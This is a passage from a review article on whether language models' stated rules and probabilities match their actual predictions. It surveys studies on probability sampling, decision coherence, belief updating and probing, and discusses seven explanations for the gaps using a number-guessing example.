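| Liu and colleagues | The examples, which allow only one rule | Direct answers and stated rules, in separate prompts | Yes, through the paired answers |
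| Sherburn and colleagues | A rule that the model already applies well | The stated rule and the model's own labels | Yes, but only for such rules |
| Beger and colleagues | The puzzle, with one test grid | The rule and the grid in one reply | Yes, on a single item per puzzle |
| Bazigaran and Sohn | The example sets and the possible hypotheses | Predictions of models, people and a Bayesian learner | No |
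| Padmanabhan and colleagues | The example sets and 33 number properties | Predictions with and without hints | No |
| *CogGym* | The question | Answers of models and people | No |
| *Failing to Falsify* | The hidden rule | Success with and without thinking | No, only correctness |

The studies that test agreement reach very different results. The model's stated rule and its predictions disagreed on roughly a third of the items in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but in fewer than a tenth of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. Newer models may be more consistent. But Beger and colleagues also asked for both answers in one reply, let the models state rules in free text and had people judge whether the answers matched, and any of these choices could raise the measured agreement. Running Liu and colleagues' task on a current reasoning model, once with separate prompts and once with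 a single reply, would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the design.

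## What experiments on stated probabilities have found

In other experiments, the model states a probability, a hidden quantity or a trend instead of a rule. This makes the comparison simpler, because researchers can compare a stated probability of 0.3 directly with what the model does. The results are also mixed. Some studies found that models act against probabilities they have just stated, while another found that a single degree of belief predicts most of a capable model's answers.

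### Chance questions rewritten as text to complete

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can answer a question about chance also use the answer when they write. They gave ten open models about 1,300 scenarios, each in two forms. One is a multiple-choice question, such as how likely two dice are to total 7. The other is a description of the same roll that stops just before the total, and the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each number that could come next.

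One scenario gives rates of mental health conditions among hospital workers. In surgical wards, which employ 18 percent of the workers, 8 percent have burnout and 13 percent have anxiety. Elsewhere, 16 percent have burnout and 10 percent have anxiety. A worker whose ward is unknown is therefore more likely to have burnout (14.6 percent) than anxiety (10.5 percent). When asked how likely this worker was to have anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96 percent to the correct option, "11 percent". When it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it assigned a probability of 99.08 percent to "anxiety". It then calculated both rates correctly but still wrote that anxiety had the highest rate.

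Wagner and Abend's point that one-word answers are best guesses doesn't excuse this, because the best guess was burnout. But the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. The multiple-choice question names anxiety and requires only one average, while the sentence requires an average for every condition and a comparison between them. It would have been fairer to ask which condition was most likely.

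A simpler scenario avoids this problem. The text says that a person chooses at random between options A and B, and that both are equally likely. Mondal and colleagues report that models answer the multiple-choice question correctly, but the ten models gave "A" probabilities from 0.72 to 0.99 as the next word. With six equally likely options, they gave "A" probabilities from 0.24 to 0.79 instead of the correct 0.17. Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability almost evenly over the faces of a fair die, but not when the text also mentioned the irrelevant result of an earlier roll.

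In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found an even wider gap. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, giving one answer per chat, and it answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for the answers and 0.03 for the descriptions.

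Describing the target was easy because the prompt contained it. But a gap also appeared on 100 opinion-survey questions whose real results were not in the prompt. GPT-4o's description of how the public would answer was a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the answers it gave as one simulated person at a time.

The gap seems to grow with the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, the distance for sampled answers rose from 0.24 before that training to 0.44 after its last stage. This fits Wagner and Abend's account that such training pushes models towards their single best answer. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for rules, where models were better at predicting than at stating the rule.

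### Inferring a hidden quantity and using it

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested whether models use what they have inferred. In one task, a model is given 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles removed, and a description of four types of user, with each type's average rating for every film. As the ratings arrive, the researchers ask the model which type the user is and how this user would rate one more film. They rotate the answer options through every position and average the results, which cancels any fixed preference for a position.

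The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's answers and those of an exact Bayesian calculation.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

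Larger models generally came closer to the Bayesian answer about the type but were further from it on the rating. The study's design may explain some of the growing gap on ratings, because the models saw only average ratings while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread. Suppose a type gives a film one to five stars with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that identifies the type correctly and puts all its probability on three stars has made the best guess, but its distance from the Bayesian answer is still 0.6. Larger models were similarly overconfident in a task with coin flips, where they often put the probability of heads closer to 0 or 1 than the flips supported.

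Another part of the study comes closer to testing the consistency condition. Samanta and colleagues told each model which type it had rated most probable and asked for the film rating again. This reminder should have changed little if the first prediction had already made full use of the model's beliefs about the type. Several models became more accurate, although the gains were modest and uneven. The researchers also computed a projection, with user types in place of rules, by averaging the predictions for all four types weighted by the model's own probabilities. The results were largely the same as with the top type alone.

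A medical task had a similar outcome. Patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 0.80, but errors in judging the case's urgency stayed roughly flat. Reminding the models of the style they had inferred reduced these errors for several medium and large models.

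Lei and Cooper found cases in which a model's predictions followed a trend that the model failed to name. The model predicted a curve from a few points, and a separate prompt asked it to label the overall shape, for example as "bell-shaped", "periodic" or "unclear". In some trials, the predictions rose in nearly a straight line but the model labelled the shape "unclear". In another, the pattern visibly rose but the model labelled it a decreasing line.

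The model chose the right label in other examples, and Lei and Cooper give no overall rate, so we know that such mismatches happen but not how often. "Unclear" can also be a reasonable answer, since many curves pass through a few points and each prediction may just be a best guess, but naming the wrong direction is harder to justify.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder provide the main evidence for agreement. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social-science experiments in which one condition might score higher than another. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, in numbers or in words. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient,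 and 12 of these specified a probability threshold, how bad one kind of mistake was compared with the other, or the payoffs of a bet.

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60 percent chance, then declines a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The two answers conflict, because the bet is worth taking at any probability above one third. Smolin and Wilder still count the model's behaviour as coherent if it usually declines such bets when its belief is below 70 percent and usually accepts them when its belief is higher, because anyone who knows the belief can then predict the decision.

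Their statistical method is a *latent-variable model*, which explains many observed answers by a quantity that nobody observes directly. Each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no prompt,

log-odds(yes) = α + β · log-odds(z)

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

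A language model becomes more likely to answer "yes" than "no" once z rises above the value at which the right-hand side equals zero. With α = −3.39 and β = 4, that value is 0.70. A model with a belief of 0.60 would accept the bet 15 percent of the time, and one with a belief of 0.85 would accept it 97 percent of the time. Under this formula, the switch can happen at the wrong probability, and a smaller β makes decisions noisier. The stated probability can also vary, but its average must equal z.

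The method can still fail, because it assumes that z accounts for everything the 16 answers to a case have in common. If a language model's decisions depended on something unrelated to its stated probabilities, no value of z would predict both the decisions and the probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from about two-thirds of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the fraction of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions rank correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

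For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if those other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 (0.40 above chance), the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. The strongest model also switched from "no" to "yes" near the probabilities specified in the prompts. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was described differently.

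Concordance measures only order, so it is a much looser standard than the consistency condition. In the running example, the list and the model's direct answers both rank 32 first, then 10, then 87, so concordance would be perfect even though the two differ widely on 10. Smolin and Wilder also report R², which depends on the size of the errors. The capable models reached about 0.6 to 0.9, but only after α and β had corrected for any consistent rescaling.

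Some of the agreement may also come from cases that any competent model would rank the same way. Most models would consider an elderly patient with diabetes a higher risk than a healthy young one, so one model's stated probabilities might predict another model's decisions too. Swapping answers between closely related models, as Song and colleagues did, would show how much of the agreement is specific to each model.

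All the prompts told the models to reason before answering, and the reasoning affected the belief. In a further test with two models, Smolin and Wilder generated five passages of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the passages. A model's answers in separate chats can therefore disagree even if they are consistent with the reasoning in each chat.

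*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found much less coherence in six small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The models first gave the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. In a new chat, they received the same facts and a penalty for each possible mistake, then gave a probability again and made a decision. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, it is worth intervening whenever the probability is above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. The models changed their probabilities when given the penalties and also made decisions that conflicted with the new probabilities.

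Some change is only noise, so Yamin and colleagues calculated how large it would be if the costs had no effect. They compared one new probability, with standard deviation σ₁, with the average of five earlier ones, each with standard deviation σ₂. The expected absolute difference is then

√(2/π) · √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

If both standard deviations are 0.05, this noise floor is 0.044. Training the models to make the decisions that followed from their original probabilities made them substantially more coherent, including in subject areas outside the training data. The training never used the true outcomes, so it could make the models' decisions fit their probabilities without making those probabilities more accurate.

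### How a belief responds to new evidence

Two learners can give the same probability and still react differently to the next observation. Suppose both consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely at first. One sees 1 head in 2 tosses and the other sees 20 in 40, so both put the chance of heads at 0.5. After one more head, the first learner raises its estimate to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51.

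Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep track of this difference. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses, such as "40 heads and 24 tails", and asked each model to estimate the chance of heads. For some models, they also measured the probability the model assigned to heads as the next outcome, which is an implicit prediction.

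In the smaller models, the stated estimate and the implicit prediction sometimes depended on different evidence. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by 0.10, Llama 3.1 8B's implicit prediction rose by about 0.07, but its stated estimate hardly moved. When the prompt simply stated a rate, the estimate followed it but the implicit prediction did not. The gap was smaller in stronger models and when models reasoned in writing first. Qwen3 8B's estimate, for example, followed the record closely once the model had written out a count of the heads.

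Li and colleagues then measured how firmly each model held its estimate. They added the same number of new tosses, m, to every prompt. If a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the old share of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new share, the old evidence is worth

w = m · a/S

new tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

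None of the nine models came close to this consistently. They gave the 64 earlier tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the tosses were presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 new ones when they were presented as a summary. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. Li and colleagues also chose records and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models they tested, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

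Models did much better when they reasoned first. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and they then treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether given as a summary or a record. Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out each answer afresh from the text, without keeping a running count of the evidence. Among current commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record it summarized.

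In the number game, a model's stated hypotheses could therefore match its predictions after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 but not after a fifth example. Repeating the whole check with the fifth number would reveal the mismatch without assuming how much the model's answers should change.

### Definitions, models and tasks

The studies would reach different verdicts on the running example, because each counts something different as agreement.

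| What has to match | Study | Verdict on the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely outcome | Mondal and colleagues | Agreement: a power of two is the most likely next number on both sides |
| The order of the cases | Smolin and Wilder | Agreement: 32, then 10, then 87 |
| The decision and the stated probability | Yamin and colleagues | Depends on the stakes: for 10, both sides say "no" if a "yes" requires 50 percent, but they differ if it requires one third |
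| The probabilities themselves | Jang and colleagues | Disagreement: at least 0.15 for 10 |
| The response to new evidence | Li and colleagues | Unknown without a fifth example |

Definitions can't explain all of the conflict, since some models failed even the loosest test by favouring the wrong outcome. Capability explains some of the rest, since coherence rose with capability in Smolin and Wilder's study and the clearest failures to act on stated probabilities came from small models. But larger models did not respond better to new evidence, and even GPT-6 Sol treated a record and its summary differently.

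Reasoning before the answer seems to matter more. Smolin and Wilder always prompted models to reason first, whereas the failures in *BayesBench* and in Lei and Cooper's examples occurred when models answered directly. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence because they tested the same models both ways. Three models valued 64 tosses at 21 to 151 without reasoning and at 58 to 67 with it.

The tasks also differ in how much calculation is needed to get from the belief to the answer. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts about a case all concern the same yes-or-no event, so one number is enough to answer them. Getting from a list of rules for 16, 8, 2 and 64 to a prediction about 10 takes another calculation, as does getting from a user's type to a film rating. In this respect, *BayesBench* is the better guide to the number game, although its models are much weaker than the best ones Smolin and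 Wilder tested.

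## Why stated hypotheses and predictions diverge

In the running example, the model's list implies a probability between 0.20 and 0.30 that 10 fits, but its direct answers put the probability at 0.45. The model also gives odd numbers a 0.10 chance of coming next, although neither clear rule on the list includes odd numbers. At least seven explanations could account for gaps like these, and several can be true at once. Some imply that the model has one set of weighted hypotheses and reports it badly, while others imply that no single set produces both the list and the predictions.

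### The list is a summary

A model might give some weight to dozens of rules but state only the few it weights most heavily. The invented weights below exactly reproduce all three membership readings.

| Rule | Weight | Contains 32 | Contains 10 | Contains 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 0.52 | Yes | No | No |
| Even numbers | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Even numbers up to 64 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes | No |
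| Even numbers up to 70, 80 or 90 | 0.08 in total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Powers of two except 32 | 0.03 | No | No | No |
| **Probability that it fits** | | **0.97** | **0.45** | **0.04** |

Rules that the model's list leaves out contribute 0.20 of the 0.45 for 10. A model that names only the top two rules has to reassign the remaining weight, and if most of it goes to "powers of two", its list looks much like the one in the example. The same weights give next-number probabilities of 0.61 for powers of two, 0.37 for other even numbers and 0.02 for odd numbers. The readings were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the omitted rules could explain the figure for powers of two but not the one for odd numbers.

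A list can also overstate the probability of the leading rule. A model that treats the request as a question with one right answer may state a probability closer to 1 for its best guess. Its list and its predictions would then still rank the rules and numbers in the same order, but the list would put more probability on the leading rule than the predictions imply.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In the *HypoSpace* puzzles, models missed many valid hypotheses even when asked for all of them, so a list of two or three rules is probably incomplete. But Bazigaran and Sohn found that a single hypothesis explained o1-mini's predictions better than an average over many did. If o1-mini really uses only one hypothesis, there is no larger set of hypotheses for its list to summarise.

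To test this, the experimenter can ask for five, ten and then twenty rules. If the short list was a summary, the extra rules should shift confidence away from "powers of two" and raise the projected value for 10 towards 0.45. They should also improve the match on other numbers. The experimenter needs to check this too, because a model could raise the value for 10 just by inventing rules to fill the list.

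### The two prompts invite different assumptions

The benchmark calculation with "powers of two" and "even numbers" gave 10 a probability of 0.0002 under strong sampling and 0.5 under weak sampling. The direct reading of 0.45 is close to the weak-sampling value. When answering yes or no, the model may treat 16, 8, 2 and 64 as numbers that somebody happened to check, but when looking for a rule, it may give more weight to the possibility that the program picked them. Neither prompt specifies how the examples were chosen, so both interpretations are reasonable.

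A very small shift is enough. Suppose each example had a probability θ of being a random draw from the rule's members, and otherwise was a random number from 1 to 100 that happened to fit. For an example x that belongs to h, the likelihood is

P(x|h) = θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/100

With equal priors on the two rules, a θ of 0.026 gives 10 a probability of 0.22, the list's renormalised figure, and a θ of 0.0035 gives it 0.45. The same rules and priors can therefore produce both answers if θ differs by about two percentage points. This small difference in θ has a large effect because the likelihoods of four examples multiply. These values of θ depend on the equal priors, though, and no θ gives odd numbers any probability, because neither rule contains them.

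Navarro and colleagues found that people differ widely in their sampling assumptions, and Lei and Cooper found that adding one warning changed how widely a model's predictions spread. Neither result shows that the same model makes one sampling assumption when asked for a rule and another when asked a yes-or-no question.

The experimenter can test whether different assumptions caused the gap by stating in both prompts how the examples were chosen. If they did, the gap should shrink. Another test is to add 4 and 32 to the examples. With the two values of θ above, the list's figure for 10 would fall from 0.22 to 0.13, while the direct answer would fall only from 0.45 to 0.43.

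### The predictions come from nearby examples

A learner could answer "yes" to a question about 10 without using a rule, just because 10 is close to 8. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *MIRAGE* that language models often predict in roughly this way.

In their tests, a hidden rule turns one row of digits into another. For example, a rule might replace each of the first two digits with the sum of the last two, so that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. The rules add, copy or swap digits, fill positions with a constant, or multiply a digit by one constant and add another. The model usually sees five worked examples, then either states the rule or gives the output for a new row. Other versions present the same rules as trades of goods, Python functions or strings of letters.

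The next table gives the share of correct answers for the plain rows of digits.

| Model | Rule, three digits | Output, three digits | Rule, eight digits | Output, eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The models predicted outputs more accurately than they stated rules in almost every condition, though GPT-4 on eight digits was an exception. They also usually needed fewer examples to get an output right than to state the rule.

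To test whether outputs were just easier to guess than rules, the researchers altered one of three examples to break the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74 percent for rules and 77 percent for outputs, and Claude's fell by 81 and 66 percent. The altered example would not have affected lucky guesses, so the models' outputs must also have depended heavily on the examples.

The researchers then varied how similar the examples were to the test row. They called an example near if every digit was within 1 of the corresponding digit in the test row. With five-digit rows, GPT-4o got 84 percent of outputs right when all five examples were near, 66 percent when they were random, and 49 percent when every digit of every example was more than 1 away. Success on a row also carried over better to similar rows. In one test with near examples, a model that solved a row also solved more than 90 percent of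 the rows closest to it, but in another it solved only about half of the rows drawn from the full range.

These results are consistent with prediction by similarity but don't prove it. A learner that averages over several rules should also predict better on rows similar to its examples, because rules that give the same output for one row will often do so for a row that barely differs from it. A partly wrong rule can still give the right output, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model had no rule.

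The models in *MIRAGE* date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show signs of something similar. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tested models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, reports that the models often gave an example sentence where they should have explained how a rule applied. Frontier models also tended to miss broad patterns that some human contestants described.

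If the model relies on similarity in the number game, it should give higher probabilities to 10, 14 and 18, which are each 2 away from an example, than to 38, 40 and 42, which are more than 20 away. Each of the two clear rules on the list either includes all six of these numbers or excludes all six. The 0.10 for odd numbers should also go mostly to neighbours of the examples, such as 7, 9, 15 and 17.

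A rule like "even numbers up to 20" can't explain this pattern, because it excludes 64, but other rules might. A cleaner test is to replace 8 with 32 in the examples. This leaves the likelihoods of "powers of two" and "even numbers" unchanged, but the nearest example to 10 is now 6 away instead of 2. If the model's stated hypotheses stay the same and its probability for 10 drops, it is probably using similarity to the examples.

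### Recognising a rule is easier than producing one

People can often pick a name out of a list when they can't recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the same difference in language models in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, including one that a drug called Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm that a drug was the cure before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

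In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models then produced the new answers and almost never the old ones, but they still confirmed both as correct. Similarly, a model might list only the rule "powers of two" but still accept 10 because it would also accept the rule "even numbers".

The researchers tested commercial models on share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 produced 45 percent of these facts and judged 73 percent of statements about them correctly. Guessing could account for this gap, because half of blind guesses about true-or-false statements are right. A model that recognised only the facts it could produce, and guessed about the rest, would score 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 73 percent. Guessing doesn't explain the whole gap for basketball games from around 2013. GPT-5.4 produced half of those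 scores, so the same formula predicts 75 percent correct judgments, but it reached 84 percent.

The gap can also reverse. Davidson and colleagues cite work by West and others on a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce good answers but are worse at judging them. They suggest that this arises in a different kind of task, and say it is still unclear when the gap runs in each direction. All of their own results concern facts learned in training, whereas a model has to infer the rule behind 16, 8, 2 and 64 from the prompt, so the results support the explanation only by analogy.

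If a model recognizes rules more easily than it produces them, its ratings of a supplied list should match its predictions better than its own list does. This could also happen if its own list is only a summary, but then asking it for a longer list would also improve the match. Asking for twenty entries won't help if the model can't produce the missing rules.

A model given a list of hypotheses may accept too many of them, because models tend to agree with what they are shown. GPT-5.4 accepted 82 percent of the true statements but rejected only 64 percent of the false ones. The list should therefore include unlikely rules that fit the examples, such as "even numbers except 12", and the model should have to divide a total probability of 1 among the entries.

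### Information inside the model does not reach the report

A model's activations may contain information that it doesn't put into words. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a property from the activations. For a yes-or-no property, a common probe computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of activations at one token and layer, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to cases with known labels. The language model itself doesn't change.

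Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to find what models represent about a user's request before they reply. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing and whether it changes something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?", for instance, needs only outside information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94 percent of 920 requests. When the model stated the labels itself, it got all three right for 68 percent. Three other models showed gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

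The comparison favours the probes because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt gave the model written definitions and four examples. Much of the information was also available without the model, since classifiers that used only the text of the requests scored 83 to 86 percent. The probes had a clearer advantage over these classifiers on requests with misleading wording, where the probes on Llama scored 60 percent and the text classifiers scored at most 39.

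Even a perfect probe would not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers respond more strongly to some combinations of the thousands of numbers in a token's activations than to others, but a probe can use any combination that separates the labels, including one that has no effect on the output. The information may also appear in the network only after the step that would use it. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models used the information to choose or run tools. They also didn't compare the models' reports with implicit predictions, so their study can't show that predictions use information missing from the reports.

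Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, come closer to this question. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a grid and showed models a random walk that moved from each word to one of its neighbours. The models never saw the grid itself. To find out whether the activations came to reflect it, the researchers computed

E = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

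where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i. A falling E means that neighbouring words are becoming more alike relative to the others. In four open models, this generally happened as the walk got longer, though in some cases the pattern later faded.

The models reliably chose a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. In a harder task, the models saw pairs of words that followed a rule such as "two steps down" and had to complete a new pair. They got about 40 percent right on the 16-word grid. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75 percent right, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

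Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. In their tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

The study shows that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another while its activations contain the same structure. This must be possible if implicit predictions use information that the list omits. But a model can continue a walk by repeating a step it has already seen, so success at that task doesn't prove that it used the grid.

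To test this explanation in the number game, researchers need a model whose activations they can change. They could train a probe on other sets of examples to detect how strongly the activations favour "even numbers" over "powers of two", then shift the activations towards "even numbers" after the model sees 16, 8, 2 and 64. If this information affects the predictions but not the stated hypotheses, the probability for 10 should rise while the list of hypotheses stays the same. If neither changes, the model probably doesn't use the information for either.

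### The report favours familiar rules

When a model has to state a rule, it may give one it already associates with the task, whatever the examples show. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this on five tasks, including telling real hotel reviews from fake ones and detecting pneumonia in X-rays. They asked GPT-4o for five hypotheses about each task, either with 30 labelled examples or with none, then had it classify new cases using each hypothesis.

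The best hypothesis for each task had an average accuracy of 68.6 percent both with and without examples. This could mean that GPT-4o already knew useful rules, so the researchers also reversed the labels, for instance by presenting genuine reviews as invented. The average accuracy of the best hypothesis fell by 3.4 percentage points with one prompt format and 0.4 with another. If the hypotheses had followed the reversed labels, accuracy should have fallen below 50 percent.

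In a smaller test, GPT-4o had to describe what six supposedly positive texts had in common and say which of them supported its description. Up to five of the texts were actually negative. The model consistently avoided citing the negative ones, even when they were the majority.

Liu, Yu and He did not ask for predictions without a stated rule. Such predictions might depend on the same background knowledge as the hypotheses and so agree with them. Their tasks also involved subjects on which models have a lot of background knowledge, unlike an arbitrary rule about numbers.

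The idea that reports favour *simple* rules has less support. Models found mostly simple hypotheses in *HypoSpace*, but the rules in the feature experiments by Liu, Wan and Liu listed far too many features.

In the number game, "powers of two" is a much more familiar phrase than "even numbers up to 64", so this bias would inflate the model's confidence in that hypothesis. Adding 3 to every number removes the familiarity. The examples become 19, 11, 5 and 67, and the question about 10 becomes a question about 13. "Powers of two" becomes "powers of two plus three", and "even numbers" becomes "odd numbers from 5 up". If confidence moves to the odd numbers but the prediction for 13 stays near 0.45, familiarity mainly affects the stated confidence. If the prediction rises as well, familiarity is part of the prior the model uses for both answers, so it doesn't make them inconsistent.

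### Reasoning produces a new inference

When a model reasons before listing its rules, the rules may not describe the inference behind its direct answers. The model may find a pattern, write it down and check it against the examples, producing hypotheses that played no part in those answers. These hypotheses can be more accurate than the model's predictions but still explain them poorly.

*MIRAGE* contains some indirect evidence. When GPT-4o answered directly, it stated 46 percent of the rules for rows of digits correctly and predicted 76 percent of the outputs. When prompted to work out a rule and apply it, it still stated 46 percent of the rules correctly but predicted only 56 percent of the outputs. The instruction seems to have made the model switch to a less accurate way of predicting.

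Two other studies found that reasoning can change answers without improving them. When Lepori and colleagues switched off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its accuracy rose substantially in many cases. They speculate that the model then had to rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty chain of written steps. But limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually made it less accurate. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini accept more true statements (91 percent, up from 71) but reject fewer false ones (43 percent, down from 54). The share of facts it could produce hardly changed.

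The direct test is to get both the list and the predictions with and without reasoning. Suppose the results for 10 are as follows:

| | Value implied by the list | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Each list matches the predictions made under the same setting, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.45 would come from reasoning. If the list implied 0.20 and the prediction were 0.45 under both settings, reasoning could not be the cause of the gap.

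Even when a model reasons before both stating its hypotheses and making its predictions, it can arrive at different rules in separate chats, just as it arrived at different probabilities in Smolin and Wilder's study. If this happens, lists written after the same reasoning should resemble each other more than lists written after different reasoning.

### Whether there is one set of hypotheses

Two of the explanations rule out a single set of hypotheses behind both the stated list and the predictions. If the predictions come from nearby examples, the model doesn't use a set of rules to make them, and it works out its list only when someone asks for one. If reasoning produces a new inference, the model may use weighted hypotheses for both the list and the predictions, but not the same ones.

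Different sampling assumptions are a borderline case. The model could consider the same rules with the same priors for both answers but still end up with two different sets of weights. It would then fail the consistency condition even if it reported each set accurately.

The summary explanation, by contrast, assumes that the model has a fuller set of hypotheses than it lists. The remaining explanations leave open whether such a set exists. A model might have a complete set of hypotheses but be unable to produce some of them, or it might recognise each rule only when shown it. Information that a probe can read may affect the model's predictions or have no effect at all. If the model lists hypotheses because they are familiar, the list shows little about how it makes its predictions.

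Other results don't settle the matter. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief, which makes it less likely that a capable model works out each answer from scratch, but that belief concerns one event, not a set of weighted rules. Agreement between a model's stated hypotheses and its predictions doesn't prove that both come from the same set of rules, since joint training can also produce agreement.

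| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test | Is there a single set of hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list is a summary | The list is sharper than the predictions and omits minor rules | Ask for longer lists and see whether their projections approach the predictions | Yes |
| The prompts invite different assumptions | The list changes faster than the predictions as examples are added | State in both prompts how the examples were chosen | The same rules, but with different weights |
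| Predictions come from nearby examples | Probability falls with distance from the examples, even where the listed rules make no distinction | Replace 8 with 32 and ask about 10 again | No |
| Recognising is easier than producing | Ratings of supplied rules match the predictions, but even a long list of the model's own doesn't | Supply the rules, including unlikely ones that fit | Open |
| Internal information does not reach the report | A probe predicts the model's answers better than its list does | Change the activations and see whether the predictions move without the list | Open |
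| The report favours familiar rules | Well-known rules get too much confidence, whatever the examples | Add 3 to every number | Open |
| Reasoning produces a new inference | The list matches only predictions made after similar reasoning | Get both answers with and without reasoning | Not one shared by both answers |
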